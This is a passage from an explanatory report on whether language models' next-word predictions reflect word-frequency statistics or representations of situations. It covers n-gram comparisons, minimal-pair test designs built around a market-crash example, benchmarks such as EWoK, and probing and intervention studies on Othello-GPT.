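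When three quarters of people gave the same word, even the best model gave that word a probability of only about 0.25. Jacobs and Grobol also checked whether words had the same close neighbours in meaning among the models' completions as among the human ones. The overlap was 48.7% for the model with 70 million parameters and 49.8% for the one with 2.8 billion, so size made very little difference here.

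The falling correlation seems to conflict with the regressions of Michaelov and colleagues, in which five-word probabilities had more weight in larger models. The choice of corpus may explain this. The Pythia models were trained on the Pile, but Jacobs and Grobol took their counts from Wikipedia, which is much smaller. If many of the five-token sequences never occur in Wikipedia, backoff scores them using only two or three tokens. The decline would then fit another of Michaelov and colleagues' findings, that larger models move further away from the counts of short sequences.

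Size may have the opposite effect for long sequences. When Liu and colleagues had models write text by always choosing the most probable token, the larger models agreed slightly more with the ∞-gram model. They take this as a sign that larger models memorise more and are more likely to copy their training text word for word. So a model that relies less on short sequences may be copying longer ones instead of representing situations.

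The Pythia models are all base models and are small by current standards. Jacobs and Grobol warn that their results may not hold for systems trained with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to how well its outputs score.

One could also ask 100 people to complete the market sentence and check whether the model's probabilities are closer to their answers or to the counts. A closer match with people's answers would fit the world-model explanation but wouldn't prove it, since people may also have learned from newspapers which words go with crashes.

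### Matching single predictions and estimating causes

Before these studies, Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, tried to match individual predictions with counts. Each of Nguyen's rules uses up to seven preceding tokens and can keep a token, drop it or allow any token in its place. For the market sentence, one rule would count what follows "crashed", then any word, then "investors", so "crashed and investors" and "crashed while investors" would both contribute. For each prediction, Nguyen selected from 378 rules the one whose probabilities were closest to the model's. The selected rule and the model had the same most probable token in 79% of cases for simple children's stories and 68% for Wikipedia.

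These figures are high partly because Nguyen selected each rule after seeing the model's prediction. A single rule chosen in advance, backoff from seven tokens, matched only 56.7% and 43.9%. With hundreds of rules available, one may well fit "panicked" in the market sentence, and another "celebrated" for the investor who had bet on the fall. Nguyen calls the result a description of the model's predictions rather than an explanation, because which rule will fit isn't known in advance. The share of matches on the stories was almost the same for models with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters.

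Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, asked whether counts cause the predictions. They studied factual sentences with a gap, such as "Barack Obama was born in ___", and tested for three shortcuts. Each has a counterpart in the market sentence:

| Shortcut | Barack Obama's birthplace | The market sentence |
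|---|---|---|
| Repeat a sentence from the training text | the place named in that sentence | the verb that ended that sentence |
| Use the phrase and ignore the subject | the place most often found with "was born in" | the verb most often found after "and investors" |
| Use the subject and ignore the phrase | the place most often found with "Barack Obama" | the verb most often found with "crashed" |

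The place most often found with Obama is Chicago, so a model that ignored "was born in" would get his birthplace wrong.

A correlation between counts and answers wouldn't show that a model uses such shortcuts. "Paris" and "France" often occur together because Paris is the capital of France, and a model that had learned this fact would also answer "France". One could retrain the model on altered text to see whether its answers change, but this is expensive. Elazar and colleagues instead drew a diagram of what they assumed to influence what, and used it to correct for common causes with the formula

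P(y|do(x)) = Σ P(y|x, z) P(z), summed over all values of z.

Here, x is the count that may have an effect, y is whether the model gives the answer that the shortcut would produce, and z stands for influences on both. The term do(x) means setting the count to x rather than just observing it. The formula groups cases with the same z and then averages over the groups. The shortcuts had statistically significant effects in the 32 models examined. But the correction works only if the diagram is right. If the diagram leaves out something that influences both the counts and the answers, the estimate will be wrong.

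Elazar and colleagues also explain when relying on co-occurrence is reasonable. If the training text states a fact, a model that uses this shortcut instead has failed to learn the fact properly. But if the text doesn't state the fact, the model has to guess, and it can reasonably guess from Enrico Fermi's Italian name that he was born in Rome. The market sentence always requires a guess, because it doesn't identify the crash or the investors. So even if co-occurrence causes a model to prefer "panicked", the model may still know a good deal about crashes.

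### From all words to two verbs

A measure can explain most of the variance over all words and still be a poor guide to the choice between two plausible verbs, because much of the variance comes from easy contrasts, such as "the" versus "hippopotamus". Suppose, for illustration, that log-probabilities have a standard deviation of 3. An R² of 0.9 leaves a tenth of the variance unexplained, so the typical error for one word is 3 × √0.1, or about 0.95. If the errors for two words are independent, the typical error in the gap between their log-probabilities is √2 times as large, about 1.3. With an R² of 0.5, it is 3.0.

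In the earlier example, the situation representation contributed 0.9 to a gap of 3.4 between "panicked" and "celebrated". That contribution is smaller than the typical error in either case, so a regression on word counts could explain 90% of the variance and still miss it entirely.

*Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models with corpora on the order of words in phrases like "salt and pepper". It reports that models from several families, in several languages, reliably favour the same order as the corpus but match the strength of that preference less consistently. Both orders describe the same things, so a representation of the situation gives no reason to prefer either. Models thus seem to follow usage when only usage separates the alternatives. "Panicked" and "celebrated" describe different events, so this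 result may not extend to the choice between them.

Whether the model relies on word frequencies or a model of the world, its predictions for the market sentence should correlate with counts of its training text, because training pushes either kind of model towards the frequencies in that text. Even with reporting bias, the verb with the highest count is probably also the one that best fits the situation.

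Including similarity of meaning makes the frequency explanation easier to confirm. Similarity is more than a count, because embeddings condense a huge number of passages, including many that describe how people reacted to losses. If similarity predicts the model's choice, this may be partly because the embeddings contain some knowledge about the world.

Better evidence for the frequency explanation would come from sentences in which the counts favour one verb and the situation favours the other. One would compute the counts from the model's own training text, decide how to use them before looking at its predictions, and fit

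gap = a + b × log(count ratio) + d × situation.

The gap is the log-probability of "panicked" minus that of "celebrated". The count ratio is how many times as often "panicked" occurs in similar contexts as "celebrated" does. The situation is 1 for someone who lost money and −1 for someone who gained. The frequency explanation predicts that b is positive and d is close to 0. The model would then still give "panicked" the higher probability for the investor who had bet on the fall whenever "panicked" is the more frequent word in similar contexts. The gap would also be smaller after an unusual description of the same loss if the count ratio for that wording is lower.

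A positive d would be evidence against an explanation based on those particular counts, but it wouldn't prove the world-model explanation, since the counts may have missed a cue such as "bet on the fall". Writers usually use words associated with losing money to describe people who have lost it, so ordinary text contains few suitable sentences and researchers have to write their own.

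## Experiments that change the situation while controlling the words

Researchers can write test sentences that change who gains and who loses but keep almost all the same words. Two texts that differ in only one controlled respect are called a minimal pair. If a model's prediction changes to match the new situation, counts of the words the two texts share can't explain the change. The hard part is changing the situation without adding a word that could cue the prediction by itself.

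### A score for the investor who had bet on the fall

Compare "The market crashed and the investor who had held shares ___" with "The market crashed and the investor who had bet on the fall ___". For each text, subtract the log-probability of "panicked" from that of "celebrated". The score is this gap for the investor who had bet on the fall, minus the same gap for the shareholder. A positive score means that the bet moved the prediction towards "celebrated". With invented probabilities:

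| The investor | "celebrated" | "panicked" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| had held shares | 0.002 | 0.04 | −3.0 |
| had bet on the fall | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.7 |

The score is −0.7 − (−3.0) = 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10. "Celebrated" is a twentieth as likely as "panicked" for the shareholder and half as likely for the other investor, so its relative likelihood changes tenfold. "Panicked" is still the more probable verb in both texts, so a test that recorded only the more probable verb would show no difference.

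As in the earlier comparison of the two investors, overall word frequency cancels out. To see why, write any model's prediction for a word w in a context c as

log P(w|c) = f(w) + a(w, c) − log Z(c),

where f(w) is how likely the word is in general, a(w, c) is what this context adds for this word, and Z(c) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Subtracting one verb from the other within a text removes Z. Subtracting one text from the other removes f, because both texts offer the same two verbs. Only the four values of a remain. If a model's choice depended on word frequency alone, all four would be zero, and so would the score.

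But a(w, c) includes the effect of cue words, and "bet on the fall" may be a cue for "celebrated", so the score could be 2.3 whether the model relied on that cue or on the investor's position.

### Swapping the seller and the buyer

Cue words cancel as well if both people appear in the same story:

"The day before the crash Ann sold all her shares to Ben. When prices fell, Ann ___"

"The day before the crash Ann sold all her shares to Ben. When prices fell, Ben ___"

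Ann has escaped the loss and Ben has taken it on. Whatever "crash", "shares" and "fell" contribute, they contribute to both texts. The last name is different, though, and a model may have learned to expect "celebrated" after "Ann" more than after "Ben". The researcher therefore also needs the story in which Ben sold his shares to Ann. These invented figures give the gap between "celebrated" and "panicked" in all four cases:

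| Story | Gap after "Ann" | Gap after "Ben" |
|---|---|---|
| Ann sold to Ben | −1.0 | −2.4 |
| Ben sold to Ann | −1.8 | −1.6 |

The seller is ahead by 1.4 within the top row but by only 0.2 within the bottom row. The rows differ because this model is biased towards "celebrated" after "Ann" in any story. The name stays the same within each column, and the seller is ahead by 0.8 in both columns.

The two texts in a column contain the same words in a different order, apart from "her" and "his". Using two women, Ann and Beth, would remove that difference. A predictor that averages embeddings treats the texts as identical, so it would score 0. A five-word n-gram model would also score 0, because it can use only "When prices fell, Ann". To score above 0, a model has to make some use of who sold to whom.

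The model might use it crudely, by favouring "celebrated" for anyone who has sold something, or for whoever comes first in the story. Starting with the buyer, as in "Ben bought all Ann's shares", checks for an effect of order. Reversing the market checks whether the model simply favours sellers. If Ann sells the day before a rally, she misses the gain and Ben makes it. A model that always favours the seller would still put Ann ahead by 0.8, and subtracting the rally from the crash would leave 0. If the model tracks who gains, Ben should be ahead in the rally, and if his lead is also 0.8, the difference between the two markets is 1.6. No sum of word weights can produce this reversal, for the same reason given earlier for owners and bettors. "Panicked" is an odd verb for someone who has only missed a profit, so "groaned" and "cheered" would suit this version better.

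One story is not enough, since a particular name or verb may have an odd effect on the score. If a model's scores were positive or negative at random, about 50 of 100 independent stories would have positive scores, give or take 5. If 65 did, luck would be an unlikely explanation.

A model that passes all these versions isn't relying on word frequency, short sequences or averaged meanings, but it may still have a separate rule for each way of describing a trade. Such rules should work well for common wordings and badly for rare ones, so success on less familiar wordings would make this explanation less plausible. For example, the story might say that Ann "moved everything into cash", or that Ben inherited the shares from an aunt that morning. Still, a large enough collection of rules could pass any finite list of stories, so behaviour alone can't prove that a network represents who gained.

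A model can also fail for different reasons. It may not infer that Ben loses money, or it may infer this but not connect the loss with panic. To separate these explanations, one could change the ending to "When prices fell, the person who lost money was ___" and compare "Ann" with "Ben". A model that passes this test but fails with "celebrated" and "panicked" can identify the loser, so its difficulty lies in predicting the reaction or in the choice of verbs.

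### Synonyms share the probability

The choice of verbs matters because a model has to divide its probability among all the ways of expressing the same thing. Suppose it gives these probabilities for the investor who had bet on the fall:

| Pleased | | Distressed | |
|---|---|---|---|
| "smiled" | 0.035 | "panicked" | 0.020 |
| "cheered" | 0.015 | "despaired" | 0.005 |
| "celebrated" | 0.010 | "wept" | 0.005 |
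| Total | 0.060 | Total | 0.030 |

"Panicked" is twice as probable as "celebrated", yet the model assigns a pleased reaction twice the probability of a distressed one. *Elements of World Knowledge (EWOK)* (Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) lists the number of possible paraphrases among the surface properties that affect raw log-probabilities. It credits the point to Holtzman and colleagues (2021), who call the problem surface form competition.

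Taking the difference between two texts helps, but not always. In the example, "celebrated" has a sixth of the total probability of the pleased verbs. If it also has a sixth for the shareholder, that fraction cancels out of the score. But for Ann, who sold just in time, relief may be more natural than celebration. If the share of "celebrated" falls to a twelfth for her, the score drops by the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.7, which would remove nearly all of the 0.8 in the example with Ann and Ben.

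One remedy is to fix a list of verbs before looking at the model's predictions, then add up their probabilities. For a phrase such as "was relieved" or a verb of several tokens, the sum includes the probability of the whole sequence.

### Reading probabilities and asking questions

Researchers can also ask a model whether an investor who had bet on the fall would celebrate or panic. This differs from measuring probabilities because the model has to interpret the question and answer in the required format, and a chat model may answer as an assistant instead of continuing a story. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, Lenci and colleagues, 2024) describes a comparison of the two methods by Hu and Levy (2023). On four collections of sentence pairs, probabilities were on average a better indicator of what models had learned than their answers to questions.

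Kauf, Lenci and colleagues ran their own comparison on three families of models with 7 billion parameters, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. One task was to prefer "The nanny tutored the boy" to "The boy tutored the nanny". Mistral's results show how much depends on the question:

| Method | Base version | Instruction-trained version | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
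| Compare the sentences' log-probabilities | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Ask which sentence is more plausible | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Ask for a plausibility rating from 1 to 7 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Ask whether each sentence is plausible | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.25 |

Log-probabilities gave similar results across the three families. The other two families, Falcon and MPT, did no better than guessing on any of the questions, although their log-probabilities separated plausible from implausible sentences well. A model that answers the question about the investor wrongly may therefore still assign sensible probabilities to the words that could fill the blank.

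The best single result in the table nevertheless comes from asking a model a question. Careful wording may bring out more than log-probabilities do, and the models compared are small and old by current standards. As Kauf, Lenci and colleagues note, access to the log-probabilities of newer models is also becoming restricted, so for some systems outsiders can only ask questions.

### Matching contexts with outcomes

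Each item in EWoK, the collection of tests by Ivanova and colleagues, has a minimal pair of contexts and a minimal pair of target sentences. In one item, a piano is in front of Ali, who turns left in the first context and right in the second. One target says the piano is to his right, and the other says it is to his left. After he turns left, the piano is on his right, so the first target should be more probable in the first context than in the second. The other target should be more probable in the second context. A model gets one point if both comparisons are correct and half a point if only one is, and guessing earns 0.5 on average.

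Each comparison involves one target in two contexts, so it doesn't matter whether one target is more common than the other or has more paraphrases, as long as the context doesn't change how the probability is divided among the paraphrases. The invented probabilities for the two investors would earn a full point, because the bet raises the probability of "celebrated" from 0.002 to 0.01 and lowers that of "panicked" from 0.04 to 0.02. If the bet instead raised both probabilities, but raised that of "celebrated" more, the score described earlier would be positive, but the EWoK method would give only half a point.

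The collection has 4,374 items in 11 areas of everyday knowledge. Ivanova and colleagues tested 20 openly available models with 1.3 to 70 billion parameters, the newest from 2024, and collected plausibility ratings from 1,262 people. The best model scored 0.80, compared with 0.95 for people. People's answers sometimes differed from the intended ones for understandable reasons. For example, many accepted that a bakery north of someone is south of him after he turns around, although turning around doesn't change where north is. Whether readers agree on who should celebrate in the market stories would also be worth checking.

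The models' scores varied widely by area:

| Area | Average model | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social interactions (such as being polite or rude) | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Social relations (such as boss and employee) | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Properties of agents (such as preferences) | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Spatial relations (such as left and right) | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.96 |

The items on social relations include the closest match to the story of Ann and Ben. The model should conclude which of two people is the boss from the fact that one pays the other a salary. Reversing the roles leaves the words unchanged, as with the sale of shares. The average score of 0.76 suggests that these models often used the roles, but far from reliably.

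Word associations may explain part of the advantage of the easier areas. "Polite" and "respecting" are related in meaning, so a model can match them by association, whereas "left" and "right" appear near much the same words and are harder to tell apart this way. Ivanova and colleagues compared the models with a simple baseline that adds up the embeddings of the words in each sentence and picks the context most similar to the target. The models tended to do well on the same areas and versions as this baseline, but people's accuracy didn't follow that pattern. The baseline scored only 0.39, worse than guessing, probably in part because it produces a tie when two contexts differ only in word order, and a tie counts as a wrong answer. The models must therefore use more than added-up embeddings.

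In a regression, the area of knowledge still affected accuracy after accounting for sentence length, word frequency and the design of the items. The regression did not include the embedding baseline, so we can't tell from it whether social items were easier because the models had learned more about people or because the words in those items were more closely associated.

Ivanova and colleagues also made five versions of the whole collection with different names, objects and places. These changes shouldn't affect the answers, but two models' scores varied by about 0.07 between versions. An effect found only with "Ann" and "Ben" could therefore disappear with another pair of names.

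When the researchers asked the models questions instead of comparing log-probabilities, the results were usually worse. Some models gave every combination of context and target the same rating. The usual scoring gives half a point for such ties. When the researchers counted ties as errors, one model with 7 billion parameters scored only 2%, compared with 73% using its log-probabilities.

### Cue words that point the wrong way

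In EWoK the cue words are often neutral or helpful. A test is harder if they favour the wrong answer. Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023) built such tests in *Counterfactual reasoning*, using sentences about things that aren't true. After "If cats were vegetarians", the right continuation is that families would feed them cabbages, even though real cats get fish. The researchers measured how often five models gave words like "cabbages" a higher probability than words like "fish". Two of them, GPT-2 and GPT-3, predict the next word. BERT, RoBERTa and MPNet fill in a missing word using the text on both sides.

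On a large set of artificially generated sentences, GPT-3 preferred "cabbages" in 71.3% of the imaginary cases, but in only 2.5% of the cases that began with the real diet of cats. This could reflect the imagined situation or just the appearance of the word "vegetarians". The researchers therefore kept the opening and continued with "In reality", so that "fish" became correct while "vegetarians" still favoured "cabbages":

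| Model | "Cabbages" preferred in the imagined world | "Cabbages" preferred after "In reality" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 53.7% | 51.9% |
| GPT-3 | 71.3% | 28.0% |
| BERT | 34.2% | 39.4% |
| RoBERTa | 61.4% | 57.3% |
| MPNet | 66.9% | 58.1% |

Only GPT-3 changed its preference substantially. The other models' preferences appear to have depended mostly on the cue word. Even GPT-3 dropped only from 68.8% to 56.2% on a smaller set of sentences from a psychology experiment, possibly because the cue word was closer to the blank there. A market version of the experiment would have to keep the distance between the cue word and the blank constant.

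A further experiment replaced cats with "pets", about which there is no general expectation, and compared two openings. "If the pets were vegetarians" implies that they aren't, so people would feed them fish. "Because the pets are vegetarians" implies that people would feed them cabbages. GPT-3 preferred "fish" in 47.6% of cases after "if" and 32.2% after "because", so the grammar made a difference of about 15 percentage points. Without either opening, it preferred "fish" in 73.8% of cases. Mentioning vegetarians thus lowered the rate of correct answers by about 26 points, even though the "if" opening implied that the pets weren't vegetarian.

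The same method controls for the phrase "bet on the fall":

"Because Anna had bet on the fall, she made a fortune. When she saw her account, she ___"

"If Anna had bet on the fall, she would have made a fortune. When she saw her account, she ___"

Both texts contain "bet on the fall" and "fortune", which suggest celebration, but in the second she did not make the bet. A model that relied on these phrases would give "celebrated" about the same probability in both. If it tracked whether she had made the bet, "celebrated" should be more probable after the first text.

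In one item that Li, Yu and Ettinger took from the earlier psychology experiment, Helen's bank balance would be in credit if she had received her student loan, and she is either "worried" or "happy" when she checks it. GPT-3 did better on the small set that includes this item. It preferred the word that is correct after "if" in 62.5% of the "if" cases but only 33.3% of the "because" cases, where that word is wrong. The researchers suspect that the cues in this set favor different words and cancel out. "Student loan" may suggest worry, while "in credit" suggests happiness. Grammar could then have more influence, which is a reason to vary the wording even when the situation stays the same.

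GPT-3's sensitivity to "if" could also come from higher-level associations. Li, Yu and Ettinger suggest that a model with enough training text might learn how "if" and "because" change the link between a nearby cue and a later word, without representing two possible worlds. All five models were also more likely to favor an imagined fact when they more strongly preferred the corresponding real one. The researchers had not expected this, and they suggest as one possible explanation that a fact that occurs often in text may also occur often in imaginary versions. These models date from 2022 or earlier, so the figures don't show how current systems would do.

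### Unlikely events are harder than impossible ones

An investor who profits from a crash could still panic, perhaps because the broker who owes her the money has gone bankrupt, so "panicked" is unlikely for her but not impossible. In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) found that the distinction between unlikely and impossible events matters a good deal. They compared sentences such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", which use the same words, but only the first describes a possible event. They also compared "The nanny tutored the boy" with "The boy tutored the nanny", where both events are possible but the second is less likely.

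Five models, the largest with 30 billion parameters, gave the possible event a higher probability than the impossible one in 93% to 98% of pairs, and the likely event a higher probability than the unlikely one in 74% to 84%. People were right in 100% and 95% of cases, respectively. Most of the simpler methods based on which nouns go with which verbs were no better than guessing when comparing likely and unlikely events, so the models had learned more than those methods captured. But this comparison slightly favours the large models, because the simpler methods typically learned from much less text.

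The difference doesn't depend only on whether the participants are people or objects. "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle" both describe a person and a thing, but the second event is unlikely rather than impossible, and accuracy on pairs like this was between 86% and 93%. Larger models did better on sentences about two people, such as a nanny and a boy, although the largest still fell short of human accuracy. Some errors could be explained by unusual spelling or by disagreement among people about the pair, but others couldn't. Only one of the five models gave a higher score to the craftsman teaching the trainee than to the reverse, although people found this pair easy.

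Both sentences in such a pair use the same words, but one order may be more common than the other. Ivanova and colleagues point out that a model could distinguish a fox chasing a rabbit from a rabbit chasing a fox because one sentence is more common in its training text. They designed EWoK around contexts partly to avoid this. The story of Ann and Ben also avoids it, since neither name is typical of someone who escapes a crash.

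The raw probabilities also show why sentences need to be compared within pairs. When the plausible version of a sentence got a high score from a model, the reversed version usually did too. The correlations between the two scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.95, whereas the correlation for people's ratings was slightly negative. The particular words therefore had a large effect on a model's score whatever event they described, so the absolute probability of "The investor celebrated" would reveal little about how plausible the event is according to the model.

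Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues also tested whether models give similar scores to different descriptions of the same event. The models' scores for active and passive versions of a sentence had correlations of 0.79 to 0.93, not far below the 0.96 for people. When the researchers replaced the words with near-synonyms, for example changing "bought" to "purchased", the correlations fell to between 0.27 and 0.56, compared with 0.90 for people. This drop fits the idea that particular words influence the scores. It is some evidence against a simple world-model explanation, which implies that both sentences should lead to much the same representation, but it doesn't refute it. "Purchased" is rarer than "bought", and a model that represents the same event in both cases would still have to give the rarer word a lower probability.

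### One word or the whole sentence

A test of the market stories could use the probability of "celebrated" or that of a longer continuation, such as "celebrated with champagne until midnight". The longer version sounds more informative, but the extra words can hide the effect. The log-probability of the whole continuation is

log P("celebrated" | story) + log P("with champagne until midnight" | story, "celebrated").

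Champagne is a likely detail after "celebrated" for any investor. If it is slightly more probable for the shareholder, the second term reduces the difference in the first.

Kauf, Lenci and colleagues observed this with 100 short stories from an earlier study of human readers. In one, a girl has "a little beak and a bright yellow tail". This makes sense if the previous sentence says she dressed up as a canary for Halloween, but not if it says only that she is a very cute child. The word "beak" was more probable after the helpful sentence in 90% to 99% of the stories, depending on the model, but the whole sentence was more probable in only 76% to 84%. Once "beak" had appeared, the models quickly adjusted, and sometimes gave the yellow tail a higher probability in the story where it made no sense.

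The high figures for single words are weak evidence that the model represents the girl's costume. The helpful sentence contains "canary" and the other one doesn't, so an association between "canary" and "beak" could produce the same result. A stricter test would mention a canary in both stories and change only who dressed up as one, as the story of Ann and Ben changes only who sold the shares.

### Inferring emotions from goals and outcomes

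The tests closest to the market sentence concern people with different interests in the same event. They can involve predicting the emotion from the interest or inferring the interest from the emotion. The earlier calculation was of the second kind, since the probability that an investor had bet on the fall rose from 5% to 68% once we learned that she had celebrated.

*What's Next in Affective Modeling?* (Yongsatianchot, Theill-Madsen and Marsella, 2023) tested GPT-4 with questions about football. In one, a spectator called Robert is anxious while Team A is attacking, and GPT-4 has to say which team he supports. GPT-4 answered all 22 football questions correctly, including questions about a goal or a missed shot. A goal, like a market crash, is good for some people and bad for others, so the event alone doesn't determine Robert's emotion.

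The researchers then used Quidditch, the fictional sport in the Harry Potter novels. Catching a small winged ball, the golden snitch, earns 150 points and ends the game. This usually wins the game, but a team 160 points behind loses by 10 if it catches the snitch. The catch is then bad news for the team's supporters, much as a crash is good news for someone who has bet on it. GPT-4 answered 8 of the 30 Quidditch questions wrong. Four of these were about this losing catch, and it justified some of its correct answers about the same catch by saying, wrongly, that the catch gave the team a chance to win.

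When the researchers asked how many points the snitch was worth, GPT-4 answered correctly. They then asked it to use this information to revise its earlier answers, and it got all of them right. It had therefore learned the rule during training but failed to apply it the first time. A model that can explain how to bet on a fall could likewise fail to use that knowledge and predict panic after the crash. The correction is weaker evidence than a correct first answer because the researchers had already directed GPT-4 to the relevant fact.

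The test is small and has no matched versions to control for cue words. GPT-4's answers also depended on which questions it received together. When it received several similar questions at once, it could work out from Robert's anger which team he supported, but when it received that question alone, it replied that there wasn't enough information.

*Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (Yeo and Jaidka, 2025) tests more systematically whether a model can infer an emotion from a situation. It uses appraisal theory, according to which a person's emotion depends on how they evaluate an event, including whether it helps or harms their goals, whether it is fair and who is responsible. The paper's 432 short texts describe a choice between cooperating with a partner and betraying them, set in a game show, a business deal or a relationship. The texts vary the outcome, its fairness and who is responsible,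 and mostly avoid naming emotions. The model chooses the person's most likely emotion from anger, disappointment, joy, pride, regret and relief.

| Model | Agreement with the theory |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 57.9% |
| o3-mini | 55.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.0% |

Guessing would get about 17% right. Gemma beat o3-mini, a model built for step-by-step reasoning, by only about ten texts. Yeo and Jaidka suggest this is because o3-mini specialises in structured problems such as mathematics, but a difference this small doesn't need an explanation. The answers counted as correct come from appraisal theory and related experiments, not from people who read these texts, so some of the "errors" may be defensible. For example, someone who has been betrayed may reasonably be disappointed rather than angry.

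The models generally rated a person's anger highest when that person had cooperated and the partner had not. But when the text said the person found the situation unfair, some models, including Gemma, gave high anger ratings whatever the outcome. Yeo and Jaidka interpret this as a shortcut from unfairness to anger. In this report's terms, "unfair" may be acting as a cue word. The association isn't wrong in itself, since appraisal theory also links unfairness with anger. The shortcut is detectable only because the texts vary the outcome and its fairness separately.

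In the reverse task, the models received only the emotion and had to infer what had happened. From anger, disappointment and regret, they usually inferred a one-sided betrayal, possibly because that is the more familiar story. They rarely chose the case in which both people had betrayed each other, although Yeo and Jaidka consider this outcome equally bad for the person concerned. A model would make the corresponding mistake about the market if it read that Ann celebrated after a crash and concluded that she had bet on the crash, when she had only sold her shares to Ben the day before.

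## Evidence from inside the model

Test stories can't settle the question on their own, so researchers also examine what happens inside the network. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, which a series of layers revises using the numbers for earlier tokens. These numbers are the model's internal activity. In the story where Ann sells her shares to Ben before the crash, researchers would look for activity that encodes Ben's loss, then test whether the prediction depends on it.

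### Probes and interventions

A researcher could build a probe for gains and losses in four steps:

1. Write several hundred stories and label the main person in each as a gainer or a loser.
2. Run the model on the stories and record the activity at one layer and one token.
3. Use most of the recordings to fit a classifier, usually one that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results.
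4. Test the classifier on the remaining stories.

If the probe labels the remaining stories correctly, the activity contains information about who gained. This may not be a result of training, though. Even a network with random weights responds differently to different words, so its activity retains some information about the text. A powerful probe may also compute the answer itself from a record of the words. To check for both, researchers train the same kind of probe on a random network and compare the results.

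Even a probe that passes this check doesn't show that the model uses the information. Suppose the activity consists of two numbers. The first, c, measures how strongly the cue words suggest a crash, and is 2 for the market sentence. The second, s, is −1 for someone who lost money and 1 for someone who gained. In two imaginary networks, the log-probability of "panicked" minus that of "celebrated" is

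Network A: gap = 1.7 × c
Network B: gap = 1.25 × c − 0.9 × s.

Both networks have a gap of 3.4 for the ordinary investor, as in the earlier example, and a probe can read s perfectly in both. The researcher changes s from −1 to 1 and keeps c the same. The gap stays at 3.4 in network A and falls to 1.6 in network B, so only network B uses s to choose between the two verbs. Network A may use s for something else, such as predicting whether the investor buys a new car, or may not use it.

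In real networks, a property often corresponds to a direction, i.e. a particular combination of changes to many numbers, and rarely to a single number. If a linear probe computes w · x from the activity x, adding αw to x raises the probe's score by α(w · w). If the gap depends linearly on x with different weights u, it changes by α(u · w). When u · w is zero, adding αw changes the probe's score without affecting the gap.

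An intervention may also change a prediction by damaging the network. The most convincing result is therefore a change to a specific new prediction that the researcher worked out beforehand. Working out the new prediction is easiest in a world with exact rules, such as a board game.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on game records in which each token stood for the square of one move. The training data did not include the board or the rules.

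After the model trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its most probable next move in a new game was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for the untrained network. To test whether it was recalling games, Li and colleagues trained another copy on data that left out every game beginning with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. That copy's error rate was only 0.02%.

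A list of moves shows which squares have discs, but not their colours, because later moves can change a disc's colour many times. A linear probe for "black", "white" or "empty" was wrong about at least 20% of squares at every layer, not much better than the 27% to 29% for a random network. A more flexible probe, with an extra layer, was wrong about only 1.7% at the best layer. The same probe was wrong about at least 25% of squares in the random network, so the improvement came from something the model had learned.

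The linear probe had failed because of its labels. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", and linear probes then labelled over 99% of squares correctly from the end of the fourth layer onwards (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025, *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*). These labels suit the model better because it predicts moves for black and white in turn, and whether a move is legal depends only on which discs belong to the player and which to the opponent (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*). A probe for "owns shares" might similarly fail in a language model that encodes "better off" and "worse off" instead.

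To find out whether the model used the board, Li and colleagues changed the activity until the probe reported a different board, for example one with a black disc where there had been a white one. They moved the activity x in small steps,

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x,

where L is the probe's error measured against the altered board and α is the step size. This is the gradient descent that developers use in training, except that the weights stay fixed and the activity changes. Li and colleagues got the best results by repeating the change at every layer from the fourth to the eighth, since a later layer could otherwise recover the old board from activity they had left alone.

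They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If the board had eight legal moves, they took the model's eight most probable moves and counted an error for each illegal move included and each legal move missing. Against the altered board, the model's predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the intervention and 0.12 after it. In a second set of 1,000 cases, the altered boards could not arise in any legal game, and the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06. No training game had led to those positions, so the model can't have memorised what comes next. Random damage to the network would also be very unlikely to produce the right list of moves.

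Millière and Buckner describe a simpler intervention, which pushes the activity for an empty square in the direction that means "mine". The model then predicts moves as if the player had a disc there. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and conclude that all seven learned the layout of the board.

### One board, many local rules

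These results don't show how the model works out the board. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin and colleagues, 2024) argues that it uses many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. One rule applies when a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. The model then shifts its record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs", regardless of who owned the discs on B4 and C4. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then have to correct the result.

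Lin and colleagues also found rules for choosing moves. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that make a move on a particular square legal. Individual neurons in three of the later layers detected about three quarters of these patterns almost perfectly. Switching off such a neuron in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the move it favoured by 1.5% on average and changed the probabilities of other moves by 0.03%.

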